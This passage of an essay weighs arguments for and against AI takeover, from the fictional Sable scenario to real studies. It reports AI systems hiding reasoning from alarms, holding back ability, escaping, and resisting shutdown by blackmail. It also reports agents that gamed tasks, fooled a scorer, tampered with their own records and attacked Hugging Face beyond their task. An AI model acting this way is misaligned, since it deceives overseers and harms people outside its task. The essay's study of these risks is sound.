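Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow people even less time in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, and Soares is its president. In April 2022, Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The first of the book's three parts sets out the basic argument (Astral Codex Ten, *Book Review*). The second, titled "One Extinction Scenario" (SuperSummary study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), tells the story of Sable, an AI that a fictional company called Galvanic has just finished training.

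Galvanic runs Sable for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips and sets it mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Sable does most of its thinking in long lists of numbers instead of words. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion to a video version of the story, quotes the book's estimate that a person would need fourteen thousand years to read all the lists if each carried only as much meaning as one English word.

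During those hours Sable finds new ways to think. Galvanic's precautions against escape worked on earlier models, but Sable's thoughts are now in something like a different language, so they don't set off the alarm as they should. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further the next day on its answers, so it solves some of the problems in a way that will strengthen the thoughts it wants to keep. It could also solve the Riemann hypothesis, but holds back because a proof would attract attention.

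Sable later gets copies of itself out of the company's control. When Galvanic makes a smaller version to sell, Sable breaks in and replaces it with one of its own design. It builds obedient specialists, including one for biology, and then starts an epidemic that leaves people needing AI to treat the sick and robots to replace lost workers. People give Sable more and more computing power. Eventually it no longer needs them, and they die as it puts the planet to other uses.

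Three researchers at the AI company Mechanize complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book relies on parables where a reader would expect evidence. That is fair criticism of the story. A novelist can always decide that the alarm fails, and Sable also gets a human-like memory, a private language and a new way of thinking across many chips, all in one training run. The story can show at most that a takeover could begin without a robot army or a foolish president. The book's case that one would happen depends on the argument in its first part. Kraus thinks the case for doom rests on unsettled questions, and 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* links to several other critics and to defenders of the book.

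AI in Context also removed some of Sable's special abilities for the video. In this version, Sable thinks in words and runs as many separate copies, much as language models do now, and the plot still works. The story therefore depends less on new inventions, but the change raises the question of why all the copies would stay on the same side.

### Old and new side by side

| | Older works | *AI 2027*, race ending | Sable |
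|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the aims come from? | A badly stated instruction (the Humanoids), a grievance (Čapek's robots, AM), or no explanation (Skynet) | Training that rewards success more reliably than honesty | Training that leaves preferences nobody intended |
| One mind or many? | Usually one machine, or several that merge | Hundreds of thousands of copies, then a joint successor to two rival AIs | One mind across 200,000 chips, then copies outside |
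| How does it gain power? | People hand over weapons or the economy, or the machine seizes equipment | It gives good advice until governments depend on it | It escapes unnoticed and makes people need it |
| Open threats or concealment? | Threats from Colossus, concealment by Asimov's Machines | Concealment until the final attack | Concealment for as long as people could stop it |
| Why do people die? | Hatred, self-defence, punishment or a breakdown | They occupy land it wants | It has other uses for the planet |
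| Can people resist? | Sometimes, though usually too late | Probably not after the end of 2027 | Hardly at all once Sable has escaped |

The biggest change in the plot is that the machine hides instead of making threats. Colossus can announce itself because the President has already given it control of the missiles. Sable begins with nothing to threaten anyone with, so it has to hide. This leaves the people in its story worse off than Forbin, who knows who his enemy is. They get no ultimatum and no obvious moment to fight back.

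Concealment also makes the fear harder to test. Asimov's Susan Calvin treated the Machine's refusal to explain itself as evidence for her theory, and a believer in the treacherous turn could treat years of good behaviour the same way. But neither of the later stories requires perfect concealment. OpenBrain finds warning signs and overrules the people who found them. A real company could look for the same signs, and if it looked hard and kept finding nothing, that should be some evidence against the fear.

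In the later accounts, people mostly die because the AI is indifferent to them. This idea already appears in Forster's story, where the repair tubes treat people as debris.

Consensus-1 is the closest parallel in *AI 2027* to the merger of Colossus and Guardian in Jones's novel. In both stories, an American AI and its foreign rival find that they have more in common with each other than with their owners. Once they combine, their owners can no longer use one against the other. Jones's computers force governments to comply by firing missiles, whereas the governments in *AI 2027* think the new system is there to carry out their own peace treaty.

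The scenario also explains why two hostile machines would trust each other, which Jones left out. The machines design the successor together and install it on both sides in stages. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own computers that already run the successor, as well as its whole enemy. This arrangement depends on each AI being able to inspect the successor well enough to know its goals, which people can't yet do with current AI systems.

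The contest could also end without a single winner. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published in early 2026, two competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain. Rivalry gives each AI a reason to expose the others' plans, which might benefit people. But the AIs also have something to bargain over, and nothing guarantees that people will have a say in what they agree.

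### Aims that nobody chose

The later accounts differ from the older ones mainly in how they explain where the machine's aims come from. Wiener feared that a machine would carry out an owner's bad instruction exactly. In the later accounts, the instruction may be good but fail to become the machine's aim.

Developers train a language model to predict a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and then adjust it repeatedly so that it scores better on tasks and on ratings of its behaviour. They don't write its aims into it line by line. OpenBrain also writes a document of goals and rules and trains its models to follow it. But the company can see only what a model does, and several different aims might lead to the same behaviour in training.

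Suppose, for example, that a company rewards honest answers, but its graders can check only 60 of every 100. Honesty scores best on those 60, but on the other 40 a confident guess scores better than an admission of ignorance, because it looks more like knowledge. A model that is honest when graders can check its answers and merely plausible when they can't will outscore one that is always honest, even though nobody asked for this behavior and the company's written rules may forbid it.

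In *AI 2027*, useful habits also become goals. An AI first gathers information and resources because they help with its tasks. Working out that reason each time takes effort, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habit, until the AI seeks information and resources for their own sake. At the end of the scenario, the AI has bred human-like creatures that sit in offices reading its results and excitedly approving of them. The creatures satisfy what remains of the drive to please people that it once learned.

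This idea also has precedents. The machines Alfred Marshall imagined would have acquired a drive to keep going without anyone building it in. Even Arthur Samuel thought that practical neural networks would require re-examining the dangers, as later writers have done.

It is much less certain how strong and lasting such aims would be. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no consensus on what goals an early human-level AI would have. Habitually guessing when nobody can check is a real fault, but to plan to fill the icecaps with factories, a system would also need aims that stay the same across very different situations and reach years into the future.

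### Losing control without a plotter

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI ever plotted against them. They say that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI gets better at each of these roles, that dependence fades, along with much of the pressure to treat people well.

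Governments funded by oil suggest what this might be like. A government funded by income tax has to keep its people fairly healthy and educated, because their work provides its revenue. One that can sell oil instead may neglect them, and some do. If AI did nearly all the work, most governments might be in the same position as those funded by oil. They could still hold elections, but citizens would no longer have the power that comes from being able to stop working.

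Butler is the obvious forerunner of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. In *Erewhon*, machines gain ground because individuals profit from using them, and in his letter, machines treat people kindly only because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to institutions, but in their account the institutions no longer need people. The other elements are in Forster's story, where the population depends on a system nobody controls and the committee isn't to blame.

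People have more ways to respond than Butler allowed. They can vote for taxes on AI companies while their votes still count, and an AI that served its user faithfully could warn her that she was losing influence. But competition makes it hard to respond, because a company or country that kept people involved in its decisions might fall behind one that didn't. Many of them would have to hold back together, as countries have managed to do with some weapons but not others.

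It might also be hard to tell whether an AI had planned the takeover. In the 2029 of *AI 2027*, leaders still appear to lead and managers to manage, and most people live in luxury on a guaranteed income. A citizen would see much the same thing if AIs had taken over without any plan. The remedies differ, though, because finding and shutting down an AI such as Agent-4 would help only if the takeover had been planned.

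### People who seize power with AI

Dubarle's concern about the people who owned the machine also has a modern form. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* in April 2025 for Forethought, a research group in Oxford. They start from the fact that anyone who seizes power has always needed many helpers. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials may leak the plan or stay at home. If AI can do their work, a small group might not need anyone else's consent.

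"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. A head of state or of a company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a system that appears to serve everybody. Or a few people could have sole access to abilities such as planning military campaigns and breaking into computers. Dubarle's argument depended on the last of these.

An AI with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on to the next AI it helps to design, just as Agent-4 shapes Agent-5. Here, though, a human would have given the first AI its loyalty.

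In this account, making AI obedient can increase the danger. People who worry about Sable would consider a system that does exactly what its owner wants a success, but it would also be ideal for a dictator. One answer is to build systems that refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Such systems would have to judge when their owners' orders are illegitimate. Asimov's Machines made similar judgments, and went further in doing so than their owners expected.

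### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt the whole account of AI takeover. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly but took decades to do so. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, and people have to learn to use them and reorganise their work. In fields where mistakes can kill people, this process is deliberately slow.

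They also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a system gets power because people connect it to something that matters, and that people can limit those connections with monitoring, restricted access and other methods from computer security. They also argue that no one would let a paperclip machine run an economy without first seeing how it handled smaller jobs. A machine that took its orders to absurd extremes would fail at those jobs and would not be given larger ones.

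Trying a system on small jobs first is a good answer to the dangers of the monkey's paw and Williamson's Humanoids, because a short trial would reveal what was wrong with them. It is a weaker answer to an AI that does small jobs well in order to be given bigger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that kind of deception as an engineering problem for developers to deal with as they build and use the systems. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that engineers usually solve problems by failing a few times first, and that the first serious failure here might leave no chance to try again.

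The two sides disagree most about speed. In *AI 2027*, the decisive progress happens inside one company, which doesn't have to wait for hospitals or regulators to adopt anything. The slow spread of AI through the rest of the economy offers little protection if AI research can move that fast inside a company, but a lot if progress depends on trying things out in the world.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than a hundred experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, took a position between these camps in February 2026. It uses "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. It judged that the systems of the time could not cause this, though they were improving at relevant abilities such as working without supervision. Experts disagreed about how likely it was. The report also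 found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of safety, because a model that can recognize a test may behave better during it than in real use.

### A thousand agents and a message board

Five months later, OpenAI accidentally provided some evidence on whether many AI agents would act as one. It had launched tens of thousands of its agents to test how well they could exploit software faults. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems, and its investigators worked at OpenAI's offices with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group.

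Some agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. While looking for a way to cheat, they found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents used this message board within a week and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work and invented rules for sharing equipment. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of the assignments while it was active.

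They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

This group formed without anyone designing it or telling it to form. Clarke's telephone network becomes conscious because it has enough connections, but these agents already had goals and could plan before they found a connection. They were also very similar. Most of the agents in the attack ran on one internal model, and they often understood messages that seem far too short on information to an outsider. Čapek's robots unite for a similar reason, and Domin's plan to give each nation's robots a different language seems more sensible now than it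 did in 1920.

The agents also behaved partly as Omohundro would have predicted. Their goal was as narrow as winning at chess, and they gathered passwords, computers and allies to achieve it. They showed less sign of self-preservation, the drive that matters most in Skynet's case. Some agents took risks that would probably ruin their own task, and sometimes ended their own runs, to learn something useful to the others. A copy that expects others to continue its work has little reason to protect itself, and this applies to Agent-4's copies as well as to these agents.

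None of this amounts to a wish to rule. The agents wanted to pass a test, and they set out to deceive its scorer. They tampered with some records of their own actions, but Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reported that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive human beings. It is alarming that many of them knew the attack was wrong and outside their task and joined in anyway, but people also do wrong to pass examinations without wanting to rule.

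Another of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, thinks the incident was much closer to a catastrophe than that comparison suggests. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expected that within about six months, leading agents would be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company. Such an operation might recruit newer models and gradually take over the company, and governments might by then depend on the company's systems. One reader of the post suggested that "rogue agency" was the wrong description, since the agents may just have been trying very hard to finish a task.

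Cotra's estimate is most convincing on numbers and cooperation, which changed enormously in half a year. It is harder to judge how far the agents had moved towards wanting power, because the group broke up when its members' tasks ended and so showed no aim beyond those tasks. She would reply that ambitions could grow as quickly as the cooperation did. The investigation couldn't settle this because the investigators and OpenAI had agreed on a scope that excluded what the agents would have done in other circumstances and how their training had produced the behaviour. Readers of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for the restrictive terms.

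The board was also less united than one might expect from its numbers. The agents got in each other's way and quarrelled, and most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never took part. The LessWrong version describes one that came across the attack, decided it was malicious and refused to help. A Humanoid could not have refused like this, because a single mind controlled them all.

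## Whether the fear's origin in fiction counts for or against it

People who think an AI takeover is nonsense often say that the idea comes from science fiction. This is only partly true, since Butler's letter and Wiener's articles weren't fiction, but most people probably first met the idea in a novel or film. An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, but it does give a reason to trust the idea less if people would have come up with it whether or not the danger was real. Several critics have argued that they would have.

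### Human ambition, capitalism and false alarms

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, argued that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." In his view, intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal. Human despots and serial killers got their desires from natural selection, and a machine need not share them. Pinker found it telling that so few people who predict disaster imagine an AI that can solve any problem but has no wish to dominate anyone.

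Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Orangutans are very intelligent but live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. In both species, males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun concluded that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They also argued that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, which AI systems did not. On this view, Skynet and HAL, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, fear death only because their writers gave them that human fear.

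In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. He still dismisses the fear, and according to CoinGeek, he has put the supposed threat down to science fiction and to watching *The Terminator* too often.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, thought the fear was really about companies. Technologists who try to imagine a superintelligence, he wrote, have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image." He discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the whole planet with strawberry fields. Technology companies, Chiang argued, also pursue one goal obsessively, ignore the damage and try to destroy every competitor. An adult can stop and ask whether what she is doing is a good idea, but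 the strawberry AI can't, and corporations seldom do because the market doesn't reward it.

The predictions behind the fear also have a poor record. Butler announced the coming supremacy of machines in 1863, and Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in 1978. Pinker complained in 2015 that human-level AI was still 15 to 25 years away, "just as it always has been". The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the idea of machines that design better machines a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. He thinks nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether one is possible.

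Together, these objections can explain the whole history of the fear without assuming that the danger is real. Writers gave machines human motives because those were the motives they knew, audiences enjoyed being frightened, and rich technologists recognised their own methods in the stories. If the fear arose this way, its popularity is not evidence that it is justified.

### A robot that only wants to fetch coffee

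Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered Zador and LeCun in an online argument in about 2019, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the chance of interference, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even though it has no hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

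Zador replied that attacking people is dangerous in the real world because they retaliate. By the same arithmetic as Skynet's, a robot facing a 1% chance of interference should leave the human alone if pressing the button carries even a 2% risk that somebody will stop it afterward. Russell's example therefore answers the charge of projection by showing that a machine can have a reason to harm people without having human desires, but it doesn't show how often that reason would be strong enough to act on.

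Alex Turner, an AI researcher who blogs as TurnTrout, wrote that both sides should have been arguing about how probable it is that seeking power is the best plan, given the world as it is and the goals an AI might have. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, questions a related step in Bostrom's argument, from the claim that power would help with many goals to the claim that intelligent agents will probably pursue it. Robbing a bank would help most people pay for most of what they want, yet very few seriously consider it.

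LeCun also argued that the robot loses its reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards, and that if such a machine did go wrong, a second machine built only to stop it would win. He added that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. Russell replied that Facebook had done exactly what LeCun called unbelievably stupid by putting the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

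The Facebook example also supports LeCun's argument, because the company noticed the mistake and changed the objective. But Facebook's software did nothing to prevent the change, and people who fear a takeover worry about software that would resist such a change.

Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, suggested that the two sides might differ mainly over how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador seemed content with a 99.9% chance of getting machines' values right, while Russell was not. A 0.1% chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive amounts to eight million deaths on average. An engineer would not get permission to build a bridge with a 0.1% chance of collapse. But nobody in the argument could show that the risk was 0.1% rather than ten times higher or lower.

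### Explaining the fear away

Chiang's argument needs a different answer, because he was explaining why people believe in the danger. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, gave one in his Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted that a corporation and a badly designed AI are alike, since each pursues one measure of success and ignores most of what people value. But he argued that an AI's resemblance to something real is no evidence that it can't exist. Fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, he wrote, but that doesn't mean nobody will ever build one.

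He also distrusted the diagnosis of projection, because anyone can make it about anything. As a mock example, he said Einstein imagined stars that swallow everything around them because star physicists like him helped science departments swallow money that should have gone to the humanities. In his own practice, he had seen amateurs tell a woman who feared that her husband hated their children that she must hate them herself, when sometimes the husband turned out to be abusing the children.

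The diagnosis also fits the history badly. The habits of Silicon Valley might explain why the fear became fashionable there in the 2010s, but they can't explain its origin. Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he wrote about machines, and Wiener disliked the people who ran American business. Bostrom worked out his theory at Oxford, and billionaires took it up afterwards.

Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was warning about capitalism, not trying to prove that AI is safe. They were partly right, although Chiang did write that the doomsayers' fears were probably genuine but didn't reflect a real threat. His comparison may even support the doomsayers, because he observed that society had failed to teach corporations any ethics, even though corporations consist of people who already have some and governments have had centuries to try. LeCun expects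 machines to be easier to control than corporations because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, but nobody can yet do that with a language model.

### What 163 quiet years are worth

How much the fear's poor record counts against it depends on when the danger could have begun. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance of a takeover between 1863 and 2063, equally likely in any year. By 2026, 163 of the 200 years have passed without one, so she should lower her estimate to about 2%. If she instead thinks no machine could have taken over before 2023, and spreads the same 10% evenly over the forty years to 2063, only three of those years have passed, so her estimate should fall to about 9.3%.

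The second way of counting is fairer to the argument, though perhaps not to everyone who has made it. Neither the Great Eastern's engines nor ENIAC could have overthrown anyone. Butler expected the process to take a very long time. Good gave dates that turned out to be wrong, which is a reason to distrust confident dates from anyone else.

As a sceptic may point out, prophets always say this time is different, so the claim needs other evidence, such as what machines can now do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 planned, divided up work and attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task. No machine could do that when Pinker wrote that progress was "hype-defyingly slow" and that people would have time to correct mistakes at every stage. He also thought it bizarre to suppose that engineers would leave out safeguards, but OpenAI had put safeguards in and the agents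 got round them.

Pinker thought the fear of AI was closer to the Y2K bug than to the Manhattan Project. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so people worried that computers would fail when 1999 became 2000. Very little went wrong, but programmers had spent years repairing the software, and people still disagree about how much would have failed without those repairs. The lack of a disaster therefore doesn't show that the fear was foolish.

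The age of an idea is weak evidence of whether it will come true. People told stories about flying for thousands of years before anyone flew, but they have also wanted perpetual motion for centuries and will never get it. The record of extinction predictions can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a success. This doesn't support any particular prediction of extinction, since every false one has the same record.

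### Villains and survivors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has done as much as anyone to spread the fear in its modern form, doesn't want people to get it from films. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) complained that more than half the time, when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first thing he heard was a mention of *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He thought these people knew the stories were invented but still treated them as historical cases, for example by asking whether a clever AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

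He had caught himself treating fiction as evidence. When someone cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about fictional injuries.

One of his objections is that a storyteller can't write "I don't know". A forecaster can give several outcomes and a probability for each, but a storyteller has to choose one, and every detail that makes the scene vivid also makes it less likely to happen exactly that way. Another is that people take their question from the film. A hundred yes-or-no choices about how the future might go would allow more than 10^30 futures, and evidence that settled 98 of them would leave only four to compare. Nearly all the work is in narrowing the possibilities to those four, and anyone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The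 Matrix* skips that work.

Fiction also distorts in predictable ways. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch. A plot needs a villain, so AM hates its prisoners and Colossus makes speeches, which makes the danger look more like malice than it need be. A plot also needs survivors, so Skynet's enemies hold out in the ruins for decades, which makes the danger look easier to resist. A film in which an engineer notices something odd in the logs and cancels the project would be as hard to sell as one about sudden extinction. Stories therefore leave out both the quickest disasters and the dullest escapes, and nobody knows which omission distorts the picture more.

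Yudkowsky's warning also applies to his own later work. Eighteen years later, he and Nate Soares put the story of Sable in the middle of their book. They present it as one way things might go, but a reader who becomes more frightened because Sable is so cunning has generalised from fictional evidence.

### How far a story should move anyone

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how little the stories should matter. Suppose that somebody who has not yet considered them puts the chance of a real danger at 10%. If the danger is real, she thinks it 95% likely that people would be telling stories like these, since a few writers would have seen it coming. If it isn't real, she thinks it 90% likely, since a struggle with a powerful machine makes a good plot in any case. Her new estimate is

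(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.095 ÷ 0.905 ≈ 10.5%.

Fiction about a world-ruling computer is only weak evidence that the danger is real. If the chance that people would write such stories is 95% when the danger is real and 90% when it isn't, the stories should raise a reader's estimate of the danger from 10% to about 10.5%. The increase is small because the ratio of 95 to 90 is close to one, since people would probably tell such stories either way.

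Dismissing the fear because it comes from films requires a ratio on the other side of one, so that stories are *more* likely if there is no danger. It is hard to see why they would be. Even with the two figures exchanged, her estimate falls only to about 9.5%. (An absence of stories would have told her more. On the original figures, if nobody had ever thought of such a plot, she should have gone down to about 5%.)

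She must also avoid counting the same evidence repeatedly. Forster took ideas from Butler, and screenwriters had seen earlier films. A hundred stories that repeat one guess provide about as much evidence as the guess alone. If she treated them as independent, each with that ratio of 95 to 90, her estimate would climb from 10% to about 96%.

The fear's origin in fiction matters a good deal for someone who got the belief from films. If *The Terminator* raised her estimate of the chance of AI takeover from 10% to 40%, she should lower it most of the way back. But the arguments of Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell don't rely on films, so someone who accepts or rejects them on their merits has no reason to revise her view because of the fear's origin.

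### Whether the stories shape the machines

Language models learn from writing that includes a great deal about evil computers, so the stories may influence the machines themselves, a possibility the arguments above leave out. Zador and LeCun were right that AI systems have no evolutionary past, but a language model learns to imitate the writing of people, who do have one. If people have projected their own ambition onto imaginary machines for a century and a half, a language model might learn that ambition from the stories.

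The hypothesis that models behave badly partly because they have read about AIs behaving badly goes by the name of self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran what they describe as the first controlled test of it. They built language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The models were alike except in what they had read about AI:

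- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text.
- The filtered model read the same text with most discussion of AI taken out.
- A third model read the ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs behave badly, making up about 1% of the total.
- A fourth read the ordinary text plus a similar quantity of documents in which AIs behave well.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good action and a bad one. The bad action always served an instrumental goal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' aims or secretly loyal to its own.

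For 2,671 of the questions, drawn from articles and similar sources, the invented documents described matching situations, with nearly 3,000 documents of each kind per question. The researchers held back the other 1,503, drawn from textbooks, and wrote no documents to match them. These are the shares of questions on which each model chose the bad action:

| Model | Matched questions | Held-out questions |
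|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to questions the documents did not cover. The bad examples had a small effect on the matched questions and none on the others, so the model seems to have learned some specific bad answers without becoming worse in general.

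A model choosing at random would pick the bad action half the time. The unfiltered model picked it 45% of the time, which is far from a settled preference for bad behavior, and even the model trained on millions of extra documents about bad AIs picked it only about half the time. These results suggest that ordinary web text taught the model little about how an AI should behave, and that it learned this from the good examples.

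The filtered model's result bears most directly on existing text, but it doesn't show that fiction was to blame. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, including stories about characters such as HAL but also general discussion of AI, such as news, research and warnings from people who study the danger. Any harm from the removed text might have come from a paper on deceptive AI as easily as from a film review.

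Tice and colleagues then trained all four models further, in the same way, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The differences shrank but did not disappear. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, while the one with good examples chose it 9% of the time.

The model trained with added bad examples unexpectedly came out better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of a bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it, because the later training has a definite behaviour to correct. The same kind of documents did have a lasting bad effect in some versions where they were added late in pretraining. So the simplest form of the hypothesis, that more evil AIs in the training data always make the final model worse, is wrong for these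 models.

The models were also small, and far behind the leading systems of 2026. The researchers had the resources for only one full training run of each kind, and they used fairly simple methods for the later training. They tested the models by asking them to pick an answer, which is much easier than carrying out a plan. A model might choose the honest option in a quiz and still cheat on a long task.

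If the results hold for larger models, writers don't need to stop writing about dangerous machines, because adding examples of AI behaving well worked much better than removing examples of AI behaving badly. Many of the good examples also show an AI considering a bad action before deciding against it.

### Claude and the blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published experiments in which an AI with access to a company's email learns that its managers are about to shut it down and that Kyle, the man in charge of the shutdown, is having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to expose him, in up to 96% of runs. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers stressed that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that a real workplace would offer more options.

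In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the result and considered three explanations for it. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded blackmail by accident, or the model might have picked up the habit from its training in other skills. Or the training in good behaviour might have consisted almost entirely of conversations, so that a model acting on its own had no guidance and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. They came to think that the third explanation was largely right. On their account, Claude takes the test for the opening of a dramatic story and continues it in the expected way, having "most likely" learned what to expect from science fiction.

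A related test gave them some evidence for this. The AI in the scenario could sabotage cancer research, and the model behaved much worse when that AI had a name other than Claude. One would expect this if the model's good behaviour belonged to a character called Claude and its ideas about other AIs came from elsewhere.

They then tried several kinds of further training. Some of their figures are averages over three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing somebody for a crime:

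- They showed the model about 10,000 situations much like the tests, in which an AI declines to do the wrong thing. Bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.
- When the AI in those examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples to about 1%.
- Conversations in which a *user* has a moral dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice did equally well, with 3 million tokens instead of about 85 million.
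- Invented documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation. In a further experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of training on the documents persisted through reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good results.

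Newspapers reported a simpler conclusion, and a typical headline was Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). In its own post on X, which appears in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company said it believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", but internet text includes much more than novels and films.

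Kutasov and colleagues measured the effect of adding good stories. They did not remove the bad ones from Claude's pretraining and test it again, so they have not measured how much of the blackmail those stories caused. Good stories might improve a model even if its faults came from somewhere else. Tice and colleagues did remove such text, but they used a much smaller model and removed all other text about AI as well. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in blaming other people's writing, although it admitted that its own later training had done nothing to correct the problem.

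The Next Web (2026) found the explanation reassuring in one respect, because a model that repeats a pattern from stories about cornered AIs need not have goals of its own. Kyle would still have been blackmailed, but the distinction matters to the fear of takeover. A model acting out a scene should misbehave mainly when its situation resembles the scene, whereas one that wanted to survive would also look for ways to do so in ordinary situations, and a takeover would need that persistence.

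The model's written reasoning fits either account. In one example, it had the goal of serving American interests, noted that it couldn't do so if it were shut down, and concluded that it had to act. Asimov's Machines reason like this, so the model may have been imitating fiction. Omohundro's argument also predicts this reasoning in any system with a goal, whatever text it was trained on. Both explanations could be true, and if they are, changing the training text would remove only one of the causes.

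Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail test and related tests, but Kutasov and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out harmful behaviour in situations the tests didn't cover. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations resembling the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar settings. The researchers didn't know which features of the stories mattered, or whether the method would keep working as models improved. They also didn't think it would stop a model from learning to cheat if another part of its training rewarded cheating.

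### What was still going wrong in 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from six companies for harmful behaviour, again in invented situations. It found models secretly changing code, helping with fraud, mislabelling records to influence what happened next, and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

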